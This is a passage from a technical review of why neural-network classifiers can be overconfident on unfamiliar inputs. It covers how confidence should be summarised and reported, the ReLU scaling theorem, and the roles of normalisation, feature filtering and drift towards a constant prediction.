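Hein and colleagues report the mean confidence of a network trained on MNIST. It was 0.991 on test digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on pictures of clothing, 0.492 on greyscale photographs and 0.463 on smoothed noise. Some of the confidence on letters is justified, since a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero.

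A set of scores with a moderate mean can include some extreme ones. On the grey photographs, which look nothing like digits, the same network reached 99.60% on individual images. Hein and colleagues trained a 100-class network to be unconfident on noise, then adjusted noise images to raise its confidence. The mean confidence was 0.013, barely above the minimum of 0.01, but the adjustment either pushed an image to 100% or had no effect. If the unaffected images were all near 0.01, about three images in a thousand received full confidence.

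The median, the middle score when the scores are in order, describes a typical input well but can hide even more. A ten-class network could be certain about 49% of the noise images and still have a median confidence of 0.1.

To count extreme scores directly, a tester can choose a threshold t and report the share of inputs above it:

S(t) = (number of inputs with c(xᵢ) > t) / n

Common choices for t are 0.95 and 0.99. The share of scores above t doesn't measure how far scores are from t. With t at 0.95, the share is zero for a network that scores 0.94 on every noise image and also for one that scores 0.10 on every image.

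A lower mean confidence is an improvement only when none of the classifier's classes is correct for the inputs. *MIRA* (2026) tests a method for adapting networks to damaged photographs of known classes, where the mean can mislead. Adding the method to an existing one, EATA, raised the mean maximum confidence on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 0.451 to 0.480. Accuracy rose by more, from 40.0% to 43.2%, so the network became slightly less overconfident even though its confidence increased.

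### Two models and five noise images

Suppose two ten-class models each receive five noise images. Model A's top probabilities are 0.99, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, while Model B's is 0.60 on every image. A top probability above 0.5 counts as an error, as in Goodfellow's experiments.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum confidence | 0.438 | 0.60 | B |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.60 | B |
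| Error rate | 20% | 100% | B |
| Average confidence on errors | 0.99 | 0.60 | A |
| Share above 95% | 20% | 0% | A |

All five summaries are correct. A is extremely overconfident once, while B is moderately overconfident all the time. A system that ignored every answer with confidence below 0.9 would act on one of A's answers and none of B's. A system that acted on every answer above 0.5 would raise one false alarm with A and five with B.

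These top probabilities don't determine the entropies. If each model divides its remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes, the average entropy is 1.73 for A and 1.55 for B, so B is more certain. But A's 0.30 could belong to a vector such as (0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10), with zero probability on the other six classes. A's average entropy would then be at most 1.07, and A would be more certain.

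Average confidence on errors is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model makes errors on five images, with confidence 0.95 on one and 0.60 on the other four. Its average confidence on errors is 0.67. Retraining then lowers each 0.60 to 0.40 and leaves the 0.95 unchanged. The four images with lower scores no longer count as errors, so the average rises to 0.95 even though confidence did not increase on any image.

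Confidence on errors can also be misleading for ordinary test images. The digit network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained misclassified 1.69% of its test images, with an average confidence of 86% on those errors. Their network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, misclassified 20.7%, with an average confidence of 66%. The digit network looks worse if judged only by its confidence on errors, although its error rate was about a twelfth of the other network's.

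Confidence on errors can also understate an improvement. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, and its error rate on altered digits was 17.9%, about a fifth of the 89.4% for the same kind of network without that training. Average confidence on the errors fell much less, from 97.6% to 81.4%.

A reader needs the error rate alongside the confidence on errors. Another solution is to report confident errors as a share of all inputs. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports the percentage of a set of difficult photographs that a model gets wrong with over 95% confidence. That figure falls when errors become rarer or less confident, but it excludes wrong answers given with 94% confidence.

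### What to report

A useful report needs at least a histogram of the scores, the sample size, any threshold, the amount of numerical saturation, and results from repeated training runs.

A histogram would make the difference between models A and B obvious. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) includes histograms of confidence and entropy for fully out-of-distribution inputs, because these inputs have no true label. It also plots how many inputs exceed each confidence level, so readers don't have to rely on one cut-off. Hein and colleagues use a logarithmic scale for the number of images, which keeps rare high scores visible. A second chart, of the predicted classes, would have shown the surplus of 5s and frogs.

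The precision of a measured percentage depends on the sample size. For an error rate e measured on n independent inputs, the standard error is about √(e(1 − e)/n). This gives 0.13 percentage points for the 98.35% that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on 10,000 digit-sized images, and 0.8 points for the 93.4% on 1,000 colour images. If a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 inputs, its true error rate could still be about 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Five inputs are far too few, since a model that is nearly certain about 20% of noise images has a 33% chance of showing no such score in a sample that small. For confidence on errors, the relevant sample size is the number of errors, which can be tiny even when n is large.

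Raising the confidence threshold for counting an error from 0.5 to 0.65 lowers model B's error rate from 100% to zero but leaves model A's at 20%. A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore make either model look better.

Numerical saturation occurs when a computer rounds a probability to exactly 1. In a ten-class problem with nine tied rivals, this happens once the top logit leads by about 10 points with 16-bit numbers, 19 with 32-bit numbers and 39 with 64-bit numbers. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves that raising the top logit beyond that point does not change the output, so very different logits produce the same score.

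*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that storing logits as 16-bit numbers, which its team did to save disk space, made confidence much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Returning to the standard 32 bits did not fully fix this. For a vision transformer tested on CIFAR-10, rounding errors affected 82% of images at 32 bits and 1.9% at 64 bits. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 85.9% at 32 bits and 94.9% at 64 bits. The paper recommends converting logits to 64-bit numbers, or dividing them by a temperature, before the softmax.

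The number format matters as well as the number of bits. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) rounded the logits of two language models that were classifying census records by income. In BF16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits, 132 records tied exactly at the decision threshold for one model and 177 for the other. In FP16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps more significant digits, the counts were 10 and 26. Saturation barely changes a mean, because 0.99999999 and 1 are nearly equal, but it creates ties in a ranking. It also makes the reverse distance infinite if another class rounds to zero. Reporting the share of scores equal to exactly 1 is an easy way to check for saturation.

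The error bars above describe one trained network. Retraining the same design from different random starting weights may give a network with quite different confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained five networks on the same toy data. All five had high entropy where the classes overlapped, but in a region without training data, some had high entropy and others had low entropy.

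Test accuracy is a poor predictor of such differences. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changing the starting weights or the order of the training data did not affect accuracy on familiar inputs, but accuracy on unfamiliar inputs often varied by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), independently trained networks of the same design differed so much that which detection method was better sometimes depended on the network used.

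Researchers have not agreed on how many runs to use. Ovadia and colleagues used ten for their digit experiments. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) examined comparisons based on five trials, each with its own random choice of which classes to treat as unknown. On one dataset of small photographs and by one measure of success, every method, including the simple softmax baseline, had more than a 15% chance of ranking first. Five trials may be enough to show that results vary, but they are often too few to rank methods with similar scores.

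## Why confidence can approach certainty far from the training data

Multiplying every value in an input by the same large number often pushes a classifier's confidence close to 100%. The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input values. Multiplying the input by five then multiplies every logit by five. Logits of (2, 1, 0) become (10, 5, 0), and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.993. Applying a softmax temperature of one fifth to the original logits would have the same effect.

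Most linear classifiers also add a constant, the bias, to each logit. Biases can determine the predicted class for small inputs, but they don't grow with the input. Suppose the weighted sums are (2, 1, 0) and the biases are (0, 3, 0). The logits are then (2, 4, 0), and the second class has the highest probability, 0.87. Multiplying the input by five changes the logits to (10, 8, 0), and the first class now has the highest probability, 0.88. Multiplying the original input by ten gives (20, 13, 0), and the first class's probability rises to 0.999. Because the weighted sums keep growing with the input, confidence keeps rising even when the input no longer resembles the training data.

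### ReLU networks are linear in pieces

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input to the network, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, each logit is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, because the layers only take weighted sums of weighted sums. The on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides, and a network with finitely many units has finitely many regions.

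One simple example is a two-class network with a single input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 2). The logit for class A is the first unit's output, and the logit for class B is three times the second unit's output.

| x | Logit for A | Logit for B | Top class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | A | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | B | 0.98 |
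| 10 | 10 | 24 | B | 0.999999 |

If all the training data lay between 0 and 4, nothing in the data would justify near-certainty at 10. The network is confident there because B's logit keeps the slope it had at the edge of the data. Confidence doesn't have to rise steadily, since it falls between 2 and 3 before it climbs.

### The theorem and its proof

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches certainty in almost every direction. Their theorem covers networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, including those with convolutions, pooling and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). Within a region, write the logits as

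z = Vx + a,

where V is a table of weights with one row per class and a is a list of constants. The condition is that V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost any input x, and any small number ε, there is a factor α such that some class gets a probability of at least 1 − ε on the scaled input αx. As α grows, that probability tends to 1.

In the first step of the proof, the scaled input αx moves outwards along a straight ray as α increases. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can't return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

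In that last region, the logit for class l is α(v_l · x) + a_l, where v_l is the class's row of V and the dot stands for the weighted sum. One class, k, has the largest v_l · x, so its logit grows fastest. Ties occur only for a vanishingly small set of inputs, which is why the theorem says "almost any". The lead of class k over each rival is

α(v_k − v_l) · x + a_k − a_l.

The first part grows without limit and the constants stay fixed, so the lead grows without limit too. The softmax probability of class k is

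p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over class l)),

with the sum running over the rivals. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, and p_k tends to 1.

The tiny network does not meet the condition when x is negative. Both hidden units are off, so both rows of V are zero, and confidence stays at 0.50 however negative x becomes. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network, and they would exempt only the region where they occurred.

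The theorem holds regardless of how the weights were learned. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) distinguishes this kind of argument, which concerns what an architecture can represent, from a proof by Xu and colleagues about what gradient descent produces. Xu's group showed that trained ReLU networks approach linear functions along any direction from the origin, which is consistent with the theorem.

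### Temperature and confidence thresholds

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent confidence from approaching certainty, because a lead that grows without limit still does so when divided by a temperature T. In a linear classifier without biases, multiplying the input by T cancels the temperature exactly. Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because multiplying the input by a large enough factor raises the confidence above any threshold below 100%.

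Hein and colleagues conclude that methods that operate on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs. That seems too strong if the output includes the logits. A lead can grow without limit only if some logit does, so a rule that rejected inputs with unusually large logits would eventually reject these. The conclusion holds for any method that treats high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar.

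### Networks that respond to distance

In a radial basis function (RBF) network, the logits depend on how close the input is to the training examples:

z_k(x) = Σ w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here x_l is the l-th training example, w_kl is its weight for class k, and γ sets how quickly the example's influence fades with distance. Far from every training example, all the exponentials are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives every class a probability of about 1/K.

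Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest of these totals. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

then every class has a probability between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε. In words, once the input is far enough from all the training data, no class can differ from an even share by more than a chosen margin. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and a margin of 0.01, the required distance is 2.64. Making A a hundred times larger raises it only to 3.40, because the exponentials shrink so quickly.

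Keeping confidence low far from the training data makes a network harder to train or worse at generalising. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that designers made ReLU and maxout networks behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. A linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, so it recognises many variations of a pattern but also responds too strongly to unfamiliar inputs. An RBF unit responds only near one point and generalises poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every model that was nonlinear enough to resist adversarial examples had high error even on its training data.

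### How much scaling noise images need

The theorem guarantees that a suitable scaling factor exists but sets no limit on its size. For four networks, Hein and colleagues generated images of uniform noise, found the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence for each, and reported the median over 10,000 trials. They also clipped the scaled images, setting every value above 1 back to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

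| Training set | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Values above 1 at that factor | Clipped images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The factor determines the third column. For example, multiplying values spread evenly between 0 and 1 by 1.5 puts a third of them above 1. After clipping, a typical SVHN test image is almost entirely white with a few coloured specks. Even networks that Hein and colleagues had trained to be unconfident on noise eventually reached 99.9% confidence, although the median factor for digits was then about 3 × 10¹⁵.

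The last column is more worrying because a camera or image file could supply the clipped images. But the proof doesn't cover them, because clipping takes the image off the ray. The percentages also don't estimate how common such images are, because Hein and colleagues chose each factor for the high confidence it produced before clipping.

### Inputs with and without a fixed range

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. A ray that starts from a black image leaves the valid range once its brightest pixel exceeds 1. An image of uniform noise nearly always has a pixel close to 1 already, so it can barely be scaled up. A program could also reject most of the scaled images in the experiment by checking for values above 1.

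The theorem therefore can't by itself explain high confidence on ordinary noise images. Nor can it predict high confidence on photographs of unknown objects, where confidence often falls. It may explain part of Goodfellow and colleagues' result on Gaussian noise, because many of the noise values lay outside the range of real digits.

Dates and many physical measurements can grow without limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extend the theorem to inputs where only some values grow, such as the date of a brain scan. Their proof treats the fixed values as part of the first layer's biases, which leaves a ReLU network whose only inputs are the growing values. The condition on the rows of V then has to hold for the growing values alone, because a network whose output didn't depend on the date could still satisfy the original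 condition, and its confidence would stay the same however large the date became.

A ReLU network trained on scans from 2005–2008 classified people as normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. Its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.10 on test scans from the training period, 0.52 on scans from 2016–2022 and 0.55 on scans from 2023–2025, though the last figure is based on only 11 scans. A score that combines precision and recall over the three groups also fell from 48.6% to 6.0% on the 2016–2022 scans, so falling accuracy may account for much of the rise in calibration error.

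Hoffmann and Klein also simulated a disease with ten severity levels and argue that the limiting behaviour appears within a few years of the training period. Outside the training period, their standard model's accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, and its calibration error was 0.64. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so it was at most 78%. That is far too high for a model that is right 14% of the time, but it also means that many predictions were not close to certain.

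To reduce the overconfidence, they averaged the probabilities over many plausible settings of the last layer's weights. Far from the data, each setting gives near-certainty, but different settings can favour different classes. If 80% of them favour one class, the averaged confidence tends to 0.8. The limit is below 1 whenever the settings disagree, but it need not be as low as 1/K. On the 2016–2022 scans, averaging lowered the first network's calibration error from 0.52 to 0.38.

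### Normalisation layers and transformers

*Exactness at Inference* notes that the theorem is about ReLU. Units such as tanh level off for large inputs, so the logits that depend on them stay within a fixed range. GELU and Swish, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, don't level off. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, show that both behave like ReLU for large inputs. Replacing ReLU with either should therefore make little difference far from the data.

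Layer normalisation makes a larger difference. It takes the values in one layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If all the values become ten times larger, so does the standard deviation, and the result hardly changes. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits after such a layer stay bounded, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1. They add that batch normalisation doesn't bound the logits. After training, it normally uses fixed averages from the training data, which makes it another linear step.

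Bounded logits still allow very high confidence. If every logit lies between −a and a, the top probability among K classes can be at most

e^a / (e^a + (K − 1)e^(−a)).

*Mitigating Measurement-Induced Training Instability in Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks for Protein Classification* (2026) derives this ceiling and a version that includes temperature. For ten classes, the ceiling is 0.45 when a is 1, 0.86 when a is 2, and 0.9996 when a is 5. Normalisation can therefore make the theorem inapplicable to a network without noticeably reducing the network's confidence.

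Ziomek and colleagues studied how layer normalisation affects infinitely wide, fully connected networks that are trained until they converge and predict a number instead of a class. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. One normalisation layer anywhere in the network bounds the expected prediction for every input. But the bound they prove increases with the number of training examples, so it can be very loose. They also show that the result depends on training, because networks with layer normalisation can fit the same data equally well and still make arbitrarily large predictions.

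In one experiment, Ziomek and colleagues trained ordinary-sized networks to predict a structural measurement of small proteins, then tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for the network without it. They point out that a bounded prediction isn't always correct, since a trend sometimes continues beyond the training data.

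In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so a large input can pass along the stream even if every block normalises what it reads. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that normalisation inside the blocks doesn't bound the stream, but a final normalisation just before the output layer bounds the prediction. Standard transformers have this final step, but their confidence can still approach certainty. With typical settings and 256 values per position, the normalised list has a length of at most 16. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, one class's score can exceed the other's by up to 16. A class that leads each of nine others by 16 gets a probability of 99.9999%.

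Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to work out a polynomial from examples and predict its next value. In training, the coefficients lay between −1 and 1. When the coefficients could be up to ten times larger, the mean squared error on straight lines rose from about 0.00001 to 27. In further tests, predictions levelled off at fixed values as the inputs grew. A model retrained without the final normalisation had no such limit, but its error rose to 36. A classifier whose logits levelled off in the same way would settle at a fixed confidence, which could be high or low.

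Softmax also divides attention among input positions inside a transformer, and large inputs can push it towards certainty there too. Naim and colleagues drew the query, the number for which the model must predict a value, from a range nine times wider than in training. The first layer's attention then narrowed to the equivalent of about 1.8 equally weighted positions. Flattening the attention didn't restore accuracy, even when they retrained the models with flattened attention.

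### An extra class whose score grows faster

Rashid and colleagues keep the ordinary network and add a class for unfamiliar inputs. In their method, PreLoad, the ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features in the last hidden layer. The extra logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, with positive weights:

z_extra = Σ wⱼhⱼ² + b, with every wⱼ > 0

When the features grow in proportion to the input, so do the ordinary logits, but the extra logit grows with the square of the input's size and eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues prove that with this extra class, no ordinary class's probability can tend to 1, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class becomes the most probable as the input moves far away in almost any direction, under a condition like the one in the original theorem.

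The guarantee applies only in the limit. Suppose there is one feature h, the ordinary logits are 2h and h, and the extra logit is 0.1h² − 3. At h = 10, the first class still has a probability of 0.99995. The extra class overtakes it only at about h = 21, and has almost all the probability by h = 30. The system also has to use the extra class, because dropping it and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to one would bring back the original overconfidence.

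An ordinary "none of these" class has no such guarantee, because its logit grows at the same rate as the others, and which class has the largest logit depends on the input's direction. Rashid and colleagues tested this with uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 and with noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction, again using thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images. Standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of these inputs in every test, and PreLoad accepted none. The results for the ordinary "none of these" class, averaged over five training runs, varied widely.

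| Training set | Scaled noise accepted | Noise moved in a random direction accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.5% | 100% |
| SVHN | 80% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 20% |

The averages of 20% and 80%, with their reported error bars, are what one and four complete failures in five runs would produce, respectively. With only one training run, the plain extra class could easily have looked perfect or useless.

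A method that handles far-away inputs well can still fail on more realistic ones. Rashid and colleagues also tested Mukhoti and colleagues' deep deterministic uncertainty method, which estimates how densely the training data fill the feature space. It rejected every far-away input, but on the usual test sets for a digit classifier it accepted 47.7% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 10.9% for a standard network and 6.6% for PreLoad. PreLoad's advantage on such images probably comes from the 300,000 unrelated pictures that Rashid and colleagues used to train its extra class. With the same pictures, the plain extra class accepted 5.7% of the unfamiliar images in the CIFAR-10 tests, and PreLoad accepted 6.0%.

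## Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs

Networks usually give unfamiliar images less confidence than familiar ones, even though the ReLU theorem applies to many of these networks. Hein and colleagues' own digit classifier, for example, was much less confident on clothing than on digits. A measure called AUROC gives the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. It would be 50% if confidence carried no information about familiarity, but in published tests it was typically between 75% and 99%. Methods designed to capture uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs usually raised it by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Pearce and colleagues tried to explain why confidence falls on unfamiliar images.

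Their explanation combines the way the output layer arranges the classes with the information that earlier layers discard.

### A logit as two lengths and a cosine

The last hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, written h. The output layer has a list of weights, wᵢ, for each class. Leaving out the bias, the logit for class *i* is the weighted sum wᵢ · h, which equals

logit for class i = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖h‖ cos θᵢ

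The double bars stand for length (the square root of the sum of the squares), and θᵢ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. The length ‖h‖ measures how strongly the features respond to the image. The cosine measures how well their pattern matches the pattern for class *i*. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite pattern.

If ‖h‖ halves, every logit halves, as it would at a temperature of 2, so confidence falls. A lower cosine for the top class usually reduces confidence too, but not always. Pearce and colleagues give an example with three classes whose weights point up, left and right. Features that point right have a cosine of 1 with the "right" class and a confidence of 0.665. Turning them slightly downwards reduces the cosine to about 0.9 but raises confidence to 0.700, because the logit for "up" falls by more than the logit for "right".

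This can't happen if the three classes are evenly spaced, at 120° to one another, because a lower top cosine then always means lower confidence. Pearce and colleagues prove this result for three classes, for two classes and, approximately, for a large number of classes.

### Evenly spaced classes

Training tends to space classes evenly. The cross-entropy loss falls when a network packs each class tightly and moves it away from the others. If the classes are equally common, the best arrangement is symmetrical, with weight lists of equal length and a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two of the K classes. Pearce and colleagues found that several trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement. The main exception was that related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions.

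With ten evenly spaced classes, the ten cosines for any image add up to zero. If the top class has cosine c and its nine rivals tie, each rival has cosine −c/9. For weights of length 1, the top logit then leads by (10/9)‖h‖c, which gives these confidences:

| Feature length ‖h‖ | Top cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
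| 0 | undefined | 0.10 |

In this example, halving either the length or the cosine lowers confidence by only about three percentage points, while halving both lowers it by 36. A network can therefore respond much more weakly to an unfamiliar image and still assign it a confidence near 100%.

To test whether the spacing of the output weights matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on three kinds of MNIST digit, either freezing the output weights in various arrangements or letting the network learn them. They used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Although every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, confidence separated digits from clothing well only when the weights were evenly spaced or learned.

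### Deep layers as filters

Spacing the classes well isn't enough to make confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network on points in a plane, it spaced its classes well, but its confidence still rose far from the data. They argue that such toy examples are misleading because they are so simple. With only two input values, the early layers have almost nothing to discard.

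Most of the information in an image's thousands of values is irrelevant to the task. Training strengthens the features that distinguish the classes and does not reward keeping the rest. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to a patch that matches its own pattern, so an image without the strokes of a digit produces weak responses in a digit classifier. If some of the strokes do appear, they are rarely in a familiar combination. Weak responses reduce ‖h‖, and unfamiliar combinations lower the top cosine. Pearce and colleagues found that both quantities tended to be smaller on unfamiliar datasets in the networks they measured.

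They also tested this filtering more broadly by training a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, a format with 2⁸¹ possible images, and showing it about 100 million random ones. The images that got the highest confidence for each digit were noisy, but all had features that resembled the digit. The network had evidently ranked random static in a sensible order, but this doesn't show that its confidence on static was low.

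Filtering also seems to improve with depth. In a comparison of networks with different numbers of layers, accuracy on digits and on clothing soon stopped rising with added layers, but deeper networks kept getting better at telling the two datasets apart.

### When unfamiliar inputs share the features

Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots. It consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots, with high confidence. The digits apparently activated the features that the network used to recognise boots, so they ended up in the same region of the last hidden layer as boots. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap. It differs from extrapolation, where an unfamiliar input lands in an empty region beyond the training data and softmax is still confident.

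To compare the two causes, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They measured the AUROC first with the entropy of the output as the score, then with a density model, which estimates how common an image's features are in the training data. The density model can detect an input in an empty region, but not one among the training images. They therefore attributed the improvement from the density model to extrapolation, and the remaining shortfall from 100% to overlap.

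| Training set | AUROC with entropy | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap was the larger cause on average and for the three sets of colour photographs, but extrapolation was the larger cause for the two simple greyscale datasets. The figures for overlap are remainders, so any weakness in the density model inflates them, although Pearce and colleagues tuned that model extensively. The figures for extrapolation include cases where the training classes overlap, because ambiguous familiar images also get low confidence. Pearce and colleagues checked separately for numerical saturation by dividing the logits by ten, which made no difference for these networks.

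A better score can detect extrapolation, but if two images have the same features, nothing computed from those features can tell them apart, so the network has to learn other features.

Pretraining may help a classifier separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on five other datasets, which covered satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. The average AUROC was 99.5% with entropy and 100.0% with the density model, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs barely overlapped. This is encouraging, but they changed the datasets as well as the training, and satellite images and pets may be easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

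Pretraining doesn't remove every confident mistake. In *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026) took a language model pretrained on clinical records and fine-tuned it to find the names of biomarkers. In a sentence about a patient with chest pain "admitted to ER", the model labelled "ER" a biomarker with a probability of 0.999. The abbreviation can stand for oestrogen receptor, which is a biomarker, but here it meant emergency room.

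### Drift towards the best constant guess

If an image activates hardly any features, the network has to answer almost without evidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that its answer then drifts towards the best constant guess, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

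best constant = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the loss, and the sum runs over the correct labels yᵢ of the N training examples. For cross-entropy, the optimal constant prediction is the class frequencies. A classifier trained on 60 dogs, 30 cats and 10 lorries would drift towards probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), both networks and people learn this constant early in training.

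Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets, six labeled with classes and two with continuous values such as a person's age. They tested the models on data that differed from the training data, including blurred or noisy images, sketches, household objects in another artistic style, new subtypes of known classes, and product reviews by other people.

They measured the size of each shift by training a separate discriminator to tell the training data from the test data. For images, the discriminator was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained ResNet-18. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability the discriminator gives that test inputs come from the test set. It is 0.5 if the discriminator can't tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

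For classifiers, they measured the remaining distance to the constant guess with the KL divergence:

distance = average over inputs of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the network's probability for class *k* and qₖ is that class's share of the training labels. If all K classes are equally common, this is the distance from uniform, which falls as entropy rises.

As the out-of-distribution score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant across images and text, convolutional networks and transformers, and three loss functions. One of these losses trains a network to predict a value and its margin of error. That margin grew as the inputs became less familiar, so smaller outputs can't fully explain the drift.

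The results are less informative about nonsense inputs than the general claim suggests. Most of the test images showed known classes in a new form, and a good classifier should sometimes stay confident on a sketch of a dog. Of the shifted product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only those the model misclassified. This probably made the drift look stronger, since classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

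Both measurements have limits. A test set of one unusual type of training image could get a high out-of-distribution score even though the network handles those images well. The distance to the constant is comparable between test sets only if the sets contain similar proportions of each class.

### Shrinking activations and the biases that remain

Kang and colleagues examined activations in networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10 while they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. Activations in the later layers weakened as the distortion increased. The weights of a trained layer respond mainly to a few directions in feature space, and the features of distorted images lay increasingly outside them. Each layer therefore passed on less of the signal, and the losses built up with depth. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and in smaller networks with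 and without normalisation layers.

When the signal from an unfamiliar input fades, the output depends mostly on the network's biases, which don't change with the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases produced the output, the result was close to the best constant guess. They also proved a version of this account for simplified two-class ReLU networks. If such a network is deep and wide enough, each layer passes on little more than a single direction, and features with almost no component in that direction at any layer nearly vanish by the output. In the proof, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the best constant guess only if those examples contain the classes in about the same proportions as the whole training set.

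Predictions don't drift toward the constant when an unfamiliar input strongly activates the learned features. Kang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with the one-step method from Goodfellow's experiments. The altered digits produced larger activations than ordinary ones at every layer, and the predictions moved away from the constant. This fits the explanation, because an attack that raises the logit of a wrong class must use patterns that the weights respond to.

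Another exception arose without an attacker, in a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Its predictions drifted towards the constant when Kang and colleagues blurred the images, but when they instead added impulse noise (random specks), activations grew and the predicted ages rose. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So even random noise can strengthen activations if it resembles a feature that the network uses, and nobody can yet predict which inputs will do so.

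### Tests on newer networks

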